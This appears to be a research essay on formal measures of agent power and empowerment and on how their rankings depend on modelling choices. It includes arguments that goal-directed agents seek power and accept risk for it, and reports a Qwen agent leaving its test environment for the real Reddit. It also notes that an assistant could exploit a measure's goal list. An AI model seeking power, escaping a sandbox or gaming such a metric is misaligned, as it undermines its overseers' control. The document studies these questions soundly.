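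Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney replies that these results also concern the risks agents will take to gain power. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 in its present situation and 0.7 in a more powerful one, but would get 0 if it tried to reach the more powerful one and failed. It will accept up to a one-in-seven chance of failure. If the more powerful situation ranks higher by interiority, every agent that isn't indifferent to all outcomes will accept some risk to reach it.

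He also argues that the relations cover more specific goals. Free information never shrinks a feasible set, because an agent can ignore what it learns. In the earlier example with three lamps and a door, an agent that must choose its button before a lamp lights opens the door with probability 1/3 whatever it does. An agent that sees the lamp first can open the door with any probability from 0 to 1. Since 1/3 lies strictly inside this range, every agent that cares whether the door opens is better off seeing the lamp. Survival also never shrinks the feasible set if, by doing nothing, a surviving agent could produce the same distribution as if it had been destroyed.

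### Why the ranking cannot be complete

All four relations leave some pairs unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could serve the same purpose. His proof uses the earlier choice between ruling out one outcome and making one more likely. Agents that want to avoid a single outcome disagree about this choice with agents that want only a single outcome.

A regular distribution can't produce only one of these two kinds of agent, but it can come arbitrarily close. So whichever situation a complete ranking puts first, some regular distribution makes agents almost certain to choose the other. Ranking the two situations as tied fails too, because distributions this skewed don't make the two choices equally likely.

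Tarsney considers a natural numerical measure, the average over all events (sets of outcomes) of the highest probability the agent can give each one. With three outcomes, the average is 0.69 for ruling out an outcome and 0.65 for favouring one. With ten, where the agent can raise its favoured outcome to 1/4 and leave the others at 1/12 each, the average is 0.56 for ruling out and 0.58 for favouring. The measure therefore ranks ruling out higher with three outcomes and favouring higher with ten, although in both cases the same two kinds of agent disagree about which situation is better.

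An agent with absolute power, meaning it can bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception. By choosing at random, it can also produce any distribution over outcomes, so its feasible set is the whole triangle and contains every other feasible set. Real agents are unlikely to achieve absolute power, but expected utility changes continuously with the feasible set, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive.

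Tarsney concludes that the results are more predictive if future AI agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. The results may predict little if the agents instead live in a world with many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want.

### Better for every goal

Adam Oberman, in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, uses inclusion as the first of two layers in a definition of power for MDPs. For each policy, he records the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state x′ taking each action a′:

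f(x′,a′) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(xₜ = x′, aₜ = a′)

The feasible set of a state contains the records of all policies that start there. State A ranks at least as high as state B if A's feasible set contains B's. Equivalently, A's optimal value is at least as high as B's under every utility function. The first condition implies the second because every record available from B is also available from A. Conversely, if B's set has a record that A's lacks, the flat-boundary argument gives a utility function under which that record beats everything in A's set.

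Taken literally, this definition never ranks two different states of the same MDP, because the sum includes the present moment. Only a robot that starts in cell 1 can spend all its time there. More generally, a record and the dynamics together determine where the agent started, so two starting states have no records in common. Leaving out the first step, as POWER does when it subtracts the current reward, puts cell 2 above cell 1 for every γ. Oberman's main application avoids the problem because it compares a person in the same state under different degrees of influence from an adviser.

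In *On the Input-Degradedness and Input-Equivalence Between Channels*, Nasser (2017) proves a similar equivalence for communication channels. One channel's output distributions all lie within the range of another's exactly when someone with the second channel could imitate the first by choosing inputs at random. The same condition holds exactly when the second channel allows at least as high a payoff in every game where a player sees a symbol, picks an input and receives a payoff that depends on the symbol and the output. Since empowerment treats actions as inputs and sensor readings as outputs, an agent whose feasible set contains another's can imitate everything the other can do. Adding a button that duplicates another or mixes the effects of two others doesn't change the comparison.

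Oberman's second layer consists of numerical measures that never give a larger feasible set a lower score. He includes POWER and empowerment among them. Such measures can't reverse a ranking by inclusion, so they can contradict one another only about pairs that inclusion doesn't rank. His example is a wealthy person who can't leave home and a poor person who can travel.

This agreement allows for ties. Suppose one button produces outcome a with probability 0.8, and b and c with probability 0.1 each. Another button does the same with a and b swapped. With these two buttons, empowerment is 0.45 bits. Adding a third button that produces a, b and c with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 enlarges the feasible set, but empowerment doesn't change because the best way to send information never uses the third button. An average over goals would rise, because agents that want c would press the third button.

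The agreement also requires the measure and the order to cover the same futures. In the earlier example of states A and B, suppose B's eight end states include all four of A's. B then ranks above A by inclusion at a two-step horizon, but one-step empowerment still ranks A higher.

A modeller can rank more pairs by considering fewer goals. The economics paper *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 2010) starts from a collection of possible preference orderings. One set of options offers more effective freedom than another if, for each ordering in the collection, it contains an option that beats everything in the other set. If the collection contains every possible ordering and ties are allowed, one set ranks at least as high as another only when it includes all of the other's options. If the collection contains only one ordering, only the best option in each set matters.

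People with opposite preferences can still agree on which of two sets of options is better. If one person prefers a to c and c to b, and another has the opposite order, both would rather choose between a and b than have only c. Inclusion doesn't rank these two sets, since an agent that wanted c most would rather have only c. Leaving that agent out makes a ranking possible, but someone has to judge that its goal doesn't matter.

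### Merging and splitting outcomes

Merging outcomes preserves an inclusion. Suppose Anna can spend the evening at home, at the office or at the gym, while Ben can only be at home or at the office. Anna ranks higher because her set contains all of Ben's options and one more. If the modeller merges home and office, Anna still ranks higher. If the modeller merges the gym with either of the others, the two tie. No merger can put Ben ahead, because it adds up the same probabilities for both people, so Anna can still match anything Ben can achieve.

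Splitting an outcome can break an inclusion. Suppose a model records only home and office, and Anna can get to either while Ben can only get home. Anna ranks higher because her set of reachable outcomes contains Ben's. The modeller then splits home into "home before dark" and "home after dark". If Anna can only get home after dark and Ben can only get home before dark, neither set contains the other, so inclusion no longer ranks them. This is reasonable, because someone who wanted to be home before dark would prefer Ben's position.

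A split leaves the ranking unchanged if both agents fully control the new detail, or if chance sets it with the same odds for both whatever they do. Suppose the agent at the fork can also shut down from the right-hand room, so that the right-hand room offers shutdown and three other end states while the left-hand room offers only shutdown. If we then record which of nine possible messages the agent leaves at shutdown, the right-hand room still ranks higher as long as the agent can leave any of the nine in either room. If the screen in the right-hand room can show only one of them, neither room ranks above the other under inclusion, but the ranking by POWER reverses, because the left-hand room rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the right-hand room stays at 0.8.

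So refining a description can remove a ranking by inclusion, but it can't reverse it. Two coarse descriptions can still give opposite rankings if neither refines the other. In the corridor, cell 2 ranks above cell 4 with the light barrier in one position and below it with the barrier in the other, as it did for empowerment. With a sensor that reports the exact cell, inclusion doesn't rank cells 2 and 4 at all.

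A ranking that holds in a detailed description therefore holds in every coarser version of it, at least as a tie. This makes detailed descriptions safer, but they rank fewer pairs. If the sensor reports the robot's last move as well as its cell, cell 2 no longer ranks above cell 1, because only a robot that starts in cell 1 can stay still and be in cell 1 one step later. Tarsney's argument about survival is just as sensitive to added detail. An idle machine and a dismantled one may affect the rest of the world in the same way, but a model that includes the machine's state gives them different outcomes.

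Absolute power also depends on the list of outcomes, and Tarsney notes that such power is arguably impossible if the list distinguishes outcomes finely enough. A ruler who can choose between war, truce and peace has absolute power over those three outcomes, but not over outcomes that also specify the weather. But if the weather has the same odds whatever anyone does, the ruler still ranks above everyone with less control over war and peace.

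### How relabelling brings counting back

Permuted inclusion ranks many more pairs. Tarsney introduces it on the grounds that a measure meant for agents with unknown goals shouldn't depend on which outcomes an agent can bring about. But this repeats the neutrality premise, which makes the ranking depend on how the modeller divides the outcomes.

In the original fork, permuted inclusion ranks the right-hand path higher. The ranking reverses once the modeller splits shutdown into nine messages, because the three end states on the right can swap places with three of the messages.

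In a deterministic model, permuted inclusion ranks sets by their number of outcomes, because a permutation can always map a set of three outcomes onto any three members of a set of nine. In a model with chance, it requires more than a larger number of outcomes, but it still works by swapping entries on the modeller's list. The same is true of permuted interiority.

The theorem by Turner and colleagues also allows relabelling, and Thorstad's Dreamland example relies on this. Under inclusion alone, Dreamland would not rank above the rest of the environment, because it contains none of the original states.

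### The cost of unranked pairs

Plain inclusion avoids these reversals but leaves most real choices unranked, because they open some possibilities and close others. Someone who moves abroad for a better-paid job can buy more but can no longer see old friends every evening, so the new feasible set doesn't contain the old one, however high the salary. Tarsney accepts that real agents will rarely, if ever, face options that plain inclusion or interiority ranks.

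He defends the relations as useful idealisations. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1966 that free information never harms an agent that maximises expected utility, and the theorem is informative even though real information is almost never free. Results about infinitely repeated games are also informative, although no real game goes on forever. Similarly, inclusion might approximately describe a class of real choices.

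The defence is reasonable when the missing options have close substitutes. Suppose that for every distribution Ben can produce, Anna can produce one that differs by at most 0.02 in the probability it gives to any event. Then, for any goal with utilities between 0 and 1, the best expected utility Anna can achieve is at most 0.02 below Ben's. Nasser applies this comparison in both directions to define a distance between channels.

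But this kind of closeness also depends on the list of outcomes. As Oberman acknowledges, the distance takes no account of how similar two states are. Suppose Ben can be certain of getting home at six o'clock and Anna can be certain of getting home at one minute past. If the model lists the two times separately, the distance between these certain outcomes is 1, the largest possible and the same as if Anna never got home. To treat a minute's delay as a small loss, the modeller has to merge the two times or decide how far apart they are.

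## Measures that fix the representation by a rule

Someone who has to compare jobs, robots or policies can't do much with an order that leaves most pairs unranked. They need a number, preferably one that doesn't depend on who built the model. One way to get this is to fix the states, or the weights on the outcomes, by a rule, so that two modellers who follow it get the same score. Some of these rules undo reversals that the corridor and the fork produced, but each rule also needs its own input.

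### Merging states that behave alike

Bisimulation, a standard tool in computer science, removes distinctions between states that don't affect anything the modeller wants to track. The modeller gives each state a label, such as the reading a sensor would show there. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same label and if, under every action, they have the same probability as each other of moving into any given class of bisimilar states. To find the classes, one groups the states by label, splits any group whose members have different probabilities of moving into some group under the same action, and repeats until no group splits.

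Suppose the label in the corridor with the display is the robot's cell. The ten versions of cell 1 share a label and lead to the same places, so they merge. The POWER of cell 2 then returns to 0.75, whether chance or the robot sets the digit. If every shutdown state has the label "off", the nine messages merge into one state. Thorstad's Dreamland also merges into one state, however large it is, because no action leads out of it.

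Bisimulation also resolves the disagreement between the two light barriers in the corridor. With the barrier between cells 2 and 3, the labels separate {1,2} from {3,4,5}. Moving right crosses the barrier from cell 2 but not from cell 1, so cells 1 and 2 fall into different classes. Moving left crosses it from cell 3 but not from cells 4 or 5, so cell 3 gets its own class. Cell 4 then differs from cell 5, because moving left from cell 4 leads to cell 3. Each cell is now its own class, and starting from the other barrier or the contact switch in cell 1 gives the same five classes. A modeller who counts these classes as outcomes, instead of the raw readings, gets the same empowerment map from all three sensors.

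The result still depends on which labels are chosen. If every state has the same label, each action leads from the single group back into it, so the group never splits. The whole corridor becomes one state, and every score is zero. If the label includes the digit, no states merge and all fourteen remain.

Bisimulation removes an action log from the model only if the log never affects a label. States that differ only in the student's unread blog are merged, so the blog disappears. But suppose the student has a button that prints the blog, and the label includes what is on the paper. Two states with different logs now lead to different printouts, so they stay separate, and every situation gets the same score again. Keeping them separate is correct, since the logs record different histories, but a modeller may want to ignore many distinctions that do show up in labels.

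Exact matching also separates states that differ only slightly. If the floor slips once in a thousand moves when the display shows 7, and never otherwise, cell 1 with the display at 7 stays separate from the other versions of cell 1. A modeller can allow small differences, but then has to choose how small. State A may then be close enough to B to match, and B to C, even though A is too far from C.

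A coarser rule would also merge states that match once their actions are renamed. Suppose states are labelled only by whether the robot is touching an end wall. The two ends of the corridor then merge, as do cells 2 and 4, which are mirror images. Moving left or right from the centre now leads to the same merged state, so the centre's one-step empowerment falls from 1.585 bits to 1, while cells 2 and 4 keep 1.585. The centre no longer ties with them for the highest empowerment because the rule ignores the difference between cells 2 and 4, even though the robot can choose which one to enter.

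### The smallest context that loses nothing

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a way for an agent to work out for itself which situations to tell apart. A context is whatever the agent knows about its situation before it acts. The empowerment of a context K averages over the situations k that the agent can distinguish:

empowerment(K) = Σ p(k) × empowerment(k)

This average is lowest when the agent knows nothing and highest when it knows the full state. Salge and colleagues define the optimal context as the one with the least entropy among those that maximize this average.

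In the corridor, suppose the robot is equally likely to start in any cell and its sensor reports the exact cell one step later. Its empowerment is 0.4 bits if it has no information about its starting cell, and averages 1.35 bits if it has the exact cell. The optimal context merges the two end cells and keeps the other three separate. At either end, the robot can choose "left" or "right" with equal probability and still get the full one bit available there, because the later reading reveals which end it started from. Merging the end cells therefore reduces the entropy of the context from 2.32 bits to 1.92 without reducing empowerment.

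Klyubin and colleagues tested the idea on an AIBO robot dog lying on a desk. The robot moved its head to a random angle every two seconds, 1,000 times, while an infra-red sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. The researchers repeatedly placed a book in front of the robot for 100 moves and then removed it. They then ran an evolutionary search for a two-state memory, based only on the robot's actions and sensor readings, that maximized empowerment. Where the book made a significant difference, the search tended to find memories that did almost as well as knowing whether the book was there.

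This is good evidence that an agent can discover a relevant distinction without anyone naming it. But the researchers first had to choose how to divide head angles and distances into bins, and without any context, empowerment ranged from 0.52 to 2.03 bits depending on that choice. Knowing about the book raised each end of that range by only about 0.1 bits. Klyubin and colleagues state that empowerment is determined once the sensors, actuators, resolution and time horizon are fixed.

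The optimal context therefore simplifies the description of where the agent starts but does not change the list of outcomes. If the sensor is a complete log of the agent's actions, its later reading reveals every action wherever the agent started, so a context with a single value loses nothing. Salge and colleagues add that the optimal context need not be unique.

### Taking the finest sensor

A modeller might try to avoid choosing a sensor by using the finest one available, or by taking the highest score over all sensors. This method works well in the theory of dynamical systems, where Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy measures how fast a system produces new information and doesn't depend on how the modeller divides up the states.

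Suppose a rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. If the starting number is random and we record at each step only whether the current number is below one half, each reading is the next binary digit of the starting number, so n readings give n bits. If we instead record which quarter the number is in, the first reading gives two digits and each later one adds only one, for a total of n + 1 bits. With 2ᵐ equal intervals, the total is n + m − 1 bits. For any fixed m, the total divided by n approaches one bit per step as n grows.

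The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the highest such rate over all ways of dividing the states into finitely many parts. Here it is one bit per step, and dividing the states into halves gives this rate. Finer divisions add only a fixed number of bits at the start, and the contribution of those bits to the average per step shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

Empowerment is a total, so those extra bits stay in the score. By the data-processing inequality, a finer sensor never scores lower. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves a related result for an agent that observes a hidden state without noise: a finer observation carries strictly more information about that state whenever it splits a reading into parts that can both occur. Refinement therefore has no natural stopping point. Another proof in the paper uses a variable that copies an m-bit action. The agent has m bits of empowerment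 over this variable, although the variable reveals nothing about the hidden state. A search over sensors that includes such copies therefore ends at the action log and its flat scores.

Dividing empowerment by the number of steps doesn't help either. If the corridor robot's sensor reports only the final cell, the total never exceeds log₂ 5, so the rate falls to zero from every cell. If the sensor reports the whole path, the rate approaches log₂(1 + √3), or about 1.45 bits per step, also from every cell. The total from the centre settles at about one bit more than the total from an end, but dividing by a growing number of steps shrinks this difference to zero. Losing the effect of the starting point is acceptable for Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which describes a whole system, but empowerment is meant to compare starting points.

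The rate also does not settle as the sensor improves. If the robot can also detect bumps against the wall, its rate rises to 1.585 bits per step. In the doubling example, the starting number determines everything that happens, so refining a division that eventually reveals this number adds no information. The robot's choices, however, add new information at every step, and a better sensor records more of it.

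Researchers who search over sensors therefore restrict the search. When Klyubin and colleagues evolved detectors on the endless grid, they allowed at most 20, all within a square 21 cells wide. Each sensor reading corresponded to one detector, so the score could not exceed log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, although the agent could reach 41 cells (5.36 bits) in its four steps. They also penalized extra detectors, and called the exact size of the penalty arbitrary.

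*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* represents a sensor as a matrix that selects parts of the state, and the identity matrix selects all of it. Even a sensor that covers the full state depends on the modeller's choice of variables, because the state contains only what the modeller has listed.

### Weights that add up

Under an additive measure, such as length or mass, the weight of a whole is the sum of the weights of its parts, so splitting an outcome does not change its total weight.

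Without noise, empowerment is the largest possible entropy of the outcome. A weighted version replaces the entropy with

Σ p(s) log₂ [ μ(s) / p(s) ]

where μ(s) is the weight of outcome s and p(s) is the probability that the agent gives it. This sum is largest when the agent chooses each reachable outcome with probability proportional to its weight, and the maximum is the logarithm of the total reachable weight. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary empowerment. At the fork, with a weight of 1 for each of the original end states, the left path scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits and the right path log₂ 3 = 1.585. Recording the nine messages at a weight of 1/9 each changes neither score.

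The same idea works for continuous outcomes. *C-STEP* (2026), a method for training mobile robots to move safely, uses volume to avoid the infinite scores that noiseless continuous systems would otherwise get. If the modeller adds a little noise, the same in every state, maximising channel capacity is equivalent to maximising the differential entropy (the version of entropy for continuous quantities) of the next state. If an agent can reach any point in a region, the highest differential entropy it can achieve is the logarithm of the region's volume. Dividing the region into smaller bins doesn't change its volume, so the score doesn't depend on bin size.

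Someone still has to decide what counts as volume. Suppose one instrument can play any pitch from 100 to 200 hertz and another any pitch from 1,000 to 1,500. In hertz, the second instrument's range is five times as wide, so it scores 2.32 bits higher. Using kilohertz would lower both scores equally, so the difference would stay the same. But in octaves, the first instrument covers 1 and the second about 0.58, so the first scores 0.77 bits higher. Both scales are additive, and splitting pitches more finely affects neither. A musician would probably use octaves, but a radio engineer might have good reason to use hertz.

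Volume also fails to compare regions with different numbers of dimensions. If a robot is confined to a rail in a two-dimensional room, the region it can reach has zero area, so it scores minus infinity however long the rail is. The modeller then has to count controllable dimensions instead.

Phase-space volume is a candidate measure from physics that doesn't depend on human interests. It measures ranges of positions and momenta together and stays constant as an isolated mechanical system evolves. However, nearly all of it concerns the arrangement and motion of molecules. For the same total energy, a burnt book and its warm surroundings occupy far more phase-space volume than an intact book does, so this measure gives much more weight to burning the book than to leaving it intact. An additive measure keeps a score from changing when an outcome is split into several, but it doesn't give a reason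 to care about one outcome more than another.

### Counting goals

A modeller can instead fix a list of things people might want and leave the states free to change. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power in state s as

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

where the sum covers all the goals g on a list. C_g(s), the person's capability for a goal, is the discounted probability that they would achieve it if they pursued it, according to a model of how people behave. It is 1 if the goal already holds, and each step of delay multiplies it by a discount factor.

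The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, which gives more weight to reliable success. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham prefer, someone who can achieve either of two goals for certain scores log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Someone with a 50% chance of achieving whichever of four goals they pursue scores log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

A goal in this measure is a set of states, so it can stand for an event such as "home by evening". If the modeller splits home into nine rooms, the event now contains nine states instead of one, but the person is just as likely to bring it about. The score doesn't change, provided that the model of the person's behaviour stays the same too. If each end state is its own goal, the protection disappears. The table gives the score, in bits, of an agent that is certain to shut down, ignoring discounting and counting only end states as possible goals:

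| Goals on the list | One shutdown state | Nine messages, chosen by the agent | Nine messages, chosen by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shut down", as an event | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each end state, ζ = 2 | 0 | 3.17 | −3.17 |
| Each end state, ζ = 1 | 0 | 3.17 | 0 |

The score is negative because the exponent squares each message's probability of 1/9, and the nine squares add up to only 1/9. Random detail can't lower empowerment, but it can lower this measure a good deal when goals are single states. With ζ = 2, a person who can choose any of k outcomes scores log₂ k, and a person who gets one of them by pure luck scores −log₂ k. Heitzig and Potham give this symmetry as a reason for choosing that value.

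In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected single-state goals as too specific for complex environments and remarked that the resulting list "would not behave well under world model refinements". An appendix to the 2026 paper nevertheless allows them as an option, out of concern that a separate list of goals invites mistakes and manipulation, for instance because some goals have many more variations than others. If every state is a goal, nobody can tamper with the list separately, and the calculation becomes much simpler in a tree-shaped model. When discounting is negligible, this version gives the left-hand room at the fork 1 bit and the right-hand room 2 bits. Recording the nine messages raises the left-hand room to 3.32 bits, which reverses the ranking. The goals therefore still depend on the modeller's choice of states.

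### What the axioms allow

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a list of requirements. Power should depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. It should rise continuously with each capability. If the capability for a goal is the same in two situations, that goal shouldn't affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an unreachable goal should change nothing. Together, these requirements imply that the score is an increasing function of a sum, with one term h(C) for each goal. The function h curves upwards because reliable success is preferred, and it takes the form C^ζ because delaying every goal equally must leave rankings unchanged. The logarithm comes from requiring that the power in two unconnected situations add up.

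This list cannot also include a requirement that splitting a goal leave its total contribution unchanged. An unreachable goal contributes nothing, so h(0) = 0, and because h increases, h(1) is greater than zero. Suppose a goal that a person can achieve for certain is split into two, either of which they can also achieve for certain. The contribution then rises from h(1) to 2h(1), and these are equal only if h(1) is zero. The same conflict between neutral counting and refinement arises here for goals.

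Heitzig and Potham mention axioms about model refinement in connection with their formula for capability, which their other axioms leave partly open. They say that refinement axioms could narrow it down but "would need complicated additional notation", and that it seemed more honest to pick the simplest formula that worked. Such axioms might also have exposed a dependence on the length of the time step. If capability had to stay the same when the modeller halved each time step, a fixed discount per step would violate the requirement.

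Heitzig and Potham's measure benefits from depending on a list of goals, because it can ignore control that nobody wants. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* gives the example of a person with four possible goals, three steps to act and a robot assistant. The assistant can either let the person flip any of seven switches that are irrelevant to the goals, while blocking the goals, or freeze the switches and make every goal achievable. Empowerment over the whole course of events is 9 bits with the switches and 3.70 bits with the goals, so an assistant that maximised it would offer the switches. Heitzig and Potham's measure is minus infinity with the switches and 2 bits with the goals.

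Adding goals can reverse that result. Suppose the list of goals also includes every possible final setting of the switches. The person can reach 64 settings in three steps, so the switches now score log₂ 64 = 6 bits. With the switches frozen, the person can reach only the four original goals and the setting already in place, which gives log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. The paper warns that a robot maximising the measure could exploit the choice of goals in this way, and leaves the remedy to a companion manuscript.

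If the goals are fixed, adding a log of past actions to the state doesn't flatten the scores, because the measure still counts only the goals on the list. *Goal Revelation* considers goals that depend on the order of events, such as eating an apple after finishing the coffee. To represent these goals as sets of states, the modeller has to record history in the state. The scores would flatten only if each separate history became a goal.

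Heitzig and Potham also suggest replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. Splitting a goal then doesn't change the score, provided the parts share the original goal's weight and the person can choose freely among them. These are additive weights again, applied to goals instead of outcomes. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot learning the weights from people's behaviour, but part of the appeal of their measure was that the robot wouldn't need to know what anyone wanted.

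### Is power relative to a frame?

Another response is to stop looking for a privileged description and to treat every score as relative to one. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue for this view of agency, which they define roughly as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. They start from four conditions that philosophers have proposed for being an agent, and argue that each depends on a commitment made by the observer:

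- An agent has a boundary. But a person using a stick could count as an agent with or without the stick.
- An agent is the source of its own actions. Whether a causal model identifies a system as such a source can depend on which variables the model contains.
- An agent has goals. But one can describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill, so some further principle has to separate meaningful goals from empty ones.
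- An agent adapts to what it senses. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs counts as adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if adapting means changing the rule.

Abel and colleagues call the set of four commitments a reference frame and conclude that agency can only be measured relative to one. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide the choice.

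The argument about boundaries also applies to power. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines empowerment from an agent's actions to its observations, so the agent's boundary must be set before empowerment can be calculated. Suppose a person presses a switch that works as intended 89% of the time. Empowerment is about half a bit if the agent is the person alone, because the action is then the press, but one bit if the agent includes the switch, because the action is then what the switch does. The argument about causal variables applies too, since power over the box can't be measured in a model that omits it.

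The other two conditions fit power less well. POWER and the measure by Heitzig and Potham cover many possible goals, so they require a list or distribution of goals but no evidence that the agent actually has one. Empowerment requires no goals, and its original form doesn't require the agent to react to anything, so a modeller could calculate it for a machine that met neither condition.

Showing that a verdict needs a frame also doesn't show that different frames disagree. Abel and colleagues argue mainly that each judgement about agency requires a prior commitment. For power, evidence of disagreement has to come from particular cases, such as the two light barriers. Some comparisons hold under many descriptions. For example, cell 2 scores at least as high as cell 1 under every sensor that reports only the robot's position. So their conclusion applies to power in that no score exists without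 a frame, but it doesn't follow that every ranking changes with the frame.

Some researchers build this relativity into their methods. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) presents a theory of agenthood that includes empowerment among its measures. It treats the choice of observations and horizons as part of defining the system, and makes comparisons only when those choices match. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) requires researchers who compare empowerment across systems to report the coarse-graining or noise model and hold it fixed. It uses the agent's own observations by default and asks researchers to flag any score based on the full state.

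Matching the choices prevents a system from scoring higher only because its model is more detailed, but it doesn't determine which matched choice to use. Suppose a forklift can stop along ten metres to within a centimetre, and a circuit assembly machine can place a part along five millimetres to within a micrometre. With bins one centimetre wide for both, the forklift has about 1,000 distinguishable positions, or 10 bits, and the assembly machine has 0 bits because its whole range fits into one bin. With bins one micrometre wide for both, the forklift still has about 10 bits, because it can't aim any more finely, but the assembly machine has 12.3.

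## Applying the measures to real systems

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to decide its next steps. It writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of that text forms tool calls, such as instructions to open a web page or save a file, and a session contains many tool calls. A modeller can treat a token, a tool call or a whole session as one action, and can define the state as the transcript, the file system of the computer the agent works on, or the affairs of the person it works for.

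Suppose an office agent can make one tool call, and an administrator is deciding what to let it do. With the first permission, it can save any one of 15 prepared notes in a private folder. With the second, it can approve a pending payment in full, approve half of it or reject it. In either case it can also do nothing. Its empowerment, in bits, is:

| State after the call | Notes only | Payment only | Both permissions |
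|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 4 | 2 | 4.25 |
| File system | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| The person's affairs | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The notes permission scores higher than the payment permission when the state is the transcript or the file system, but lower when the state is the person's affairs. A longer time horizon can reverse the result for the person's affairs. If a script emails the saved note to a customer overnight, the notes affect the person's affairs within a day, and the notes permission gives 4 bits for that state too.

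Treating tokens as actions gives much higher scores. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 100-token message can carry up to about 1,561 bits if the transcript is the state. The agent gets the same score wherever it can write 100 tokens, because the transcript is a log of its actions, as in Turner's exchange about the sales chatbot. The published estimates for language models avoid this tie by measuring what the agent tends to do instead of everything it could do.

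### Estimating empowerment from text

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduced EELMA, a method for estimating effective empowerment. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's next action and a later state when the agent acts as it normally does, without the maximisation in the original definition. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead, and γ sets the typical distance. An action is a single browser command, such as a click, in the web experiments and a single tool call in the customer-service experiments.

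When states are described in text, it is hard to tell whether two of them are the same. For example, "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same situation. Random variation in wording would not change the true mutual information, but it can ruin an estimate that counts each string as a separate state, because most strings occur too rarely to show what a different action would have done.

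EELMA therefore converts each observation into a list of numbers with a pretrained text encoder and trains small networks on top of it. The networks learn to pick out the observation that came later from others drawn at random, once given only the present observation and once given the action as well. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores, which measures how much the action helps to identify the later observation. The encoder acts as a sensor, because a difference it fails to register can't add to the estimate.

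Song and colleagues checked the method in two text games where they could also compute the answer directly, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The estimates ranked states in much the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would mean an identical order). They then had a language model reword the observations:

| Average score, in bits | Grid | Tower of Hanoi |
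|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation, fixed wording | 0.134 | 0.295 |
| Direct calculation, varied wording | 0.011 | 0.082 |
| EELMA, fixed wording | 0.149 | 0.223 |
| EELMA, varied wording | 0.155 | 0.025 |

EELMA was almost unaffected on the grid, but its average on the puzzle fell by nearly 90%. Song and colleagues conclude that such structured descriptions may need more careful conversion. Another of their tables lists a typical error of only 0.127 bits for the reworded puzzle, which is hard to reconcile with an average that is 0.27 bits too low.

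They also tested different encoders. On the reworded grid, three encoders had typical errors of 0.034 to 0.054 bits, and the smallest encoder did best. When they left one encoder frozen instead of adapting it to the task, its error rose to 0.107 bits, which is large compared with an average score of about 0.13. They report no comparable test with other discount factors, so their results don't show whether a longer horizon would change the agents' ranking.

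The web experiments tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a benchmark built from working copies of websites. In three of the four domains, models with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. In the shopping domain there was no such relationship. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39.

Some high scores came from unwanted behaviour. On the copy of the discussion site Reddit, a Qwen model left the test environment for external addresses, mostly the real Reddit, in 43 of 106 runs. The variety of pages it reached raised its score even though it failed its tasks. In a retail customer-service test where no model passed more than 7% of tasks, the smaller models invented invalid tool calls. Each kind of mistake produced its own error message, so the actions had distinguishable effects and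 the smaller models scored higher than the larger one. Treating all error messages as a single outcome would remove much of this advantage, but an analyst would first have to know about the problem.

Effective empowerment also depends on the tasks an agent receives. Suppose an agent in a room with four doors always goes through the door it is asked to use. If the requests are spread evenly, its score is 2 bits. If 97% are for one door and 1% are for each of the others, its score is 0.24 bits, even though its abilities haven't changed. EELMA never uses the goals directly, but the researchers' prompts influence which actions appear in the data.

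### Which human options an assistant counts

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses effective empowerment to train an assistant to help a person without first working out what the person wants. The method trains one encoder on the state and both parties' actions, a second on the state and the assistant's action alone, and a third on future states. The assistant earns reward when knowing the person's action makes the future easier to identify. EELMA later used the same technique.

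An option therefore counts only if the person sometimes takes it and the encoders can detect a difference in what follows. Myers and colleagues present the first condition as an advantage, since the assistant expands a person's control over outcomes they pursue. But this condition also excludes options that people have stopped trying. If someone no longer applies for jobs because every application has failed, their data contain few applications, and an assistant trained on them has little incentive to make applying easier.

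In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game *Overcooked*, the method scored 91 points, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random and 5 for AvE, the earlier method that had kept a spacecraft hovering. These tests used a program trained to imitate human players in place of a real person.

Myers and colleagues also proved that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of their measure is at most a constant times the average reward the person can earn, so high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread uniformly over the model's states. Because each state counts equally, dividing one state into nine gives it more influence on the average, as it does for POWER.

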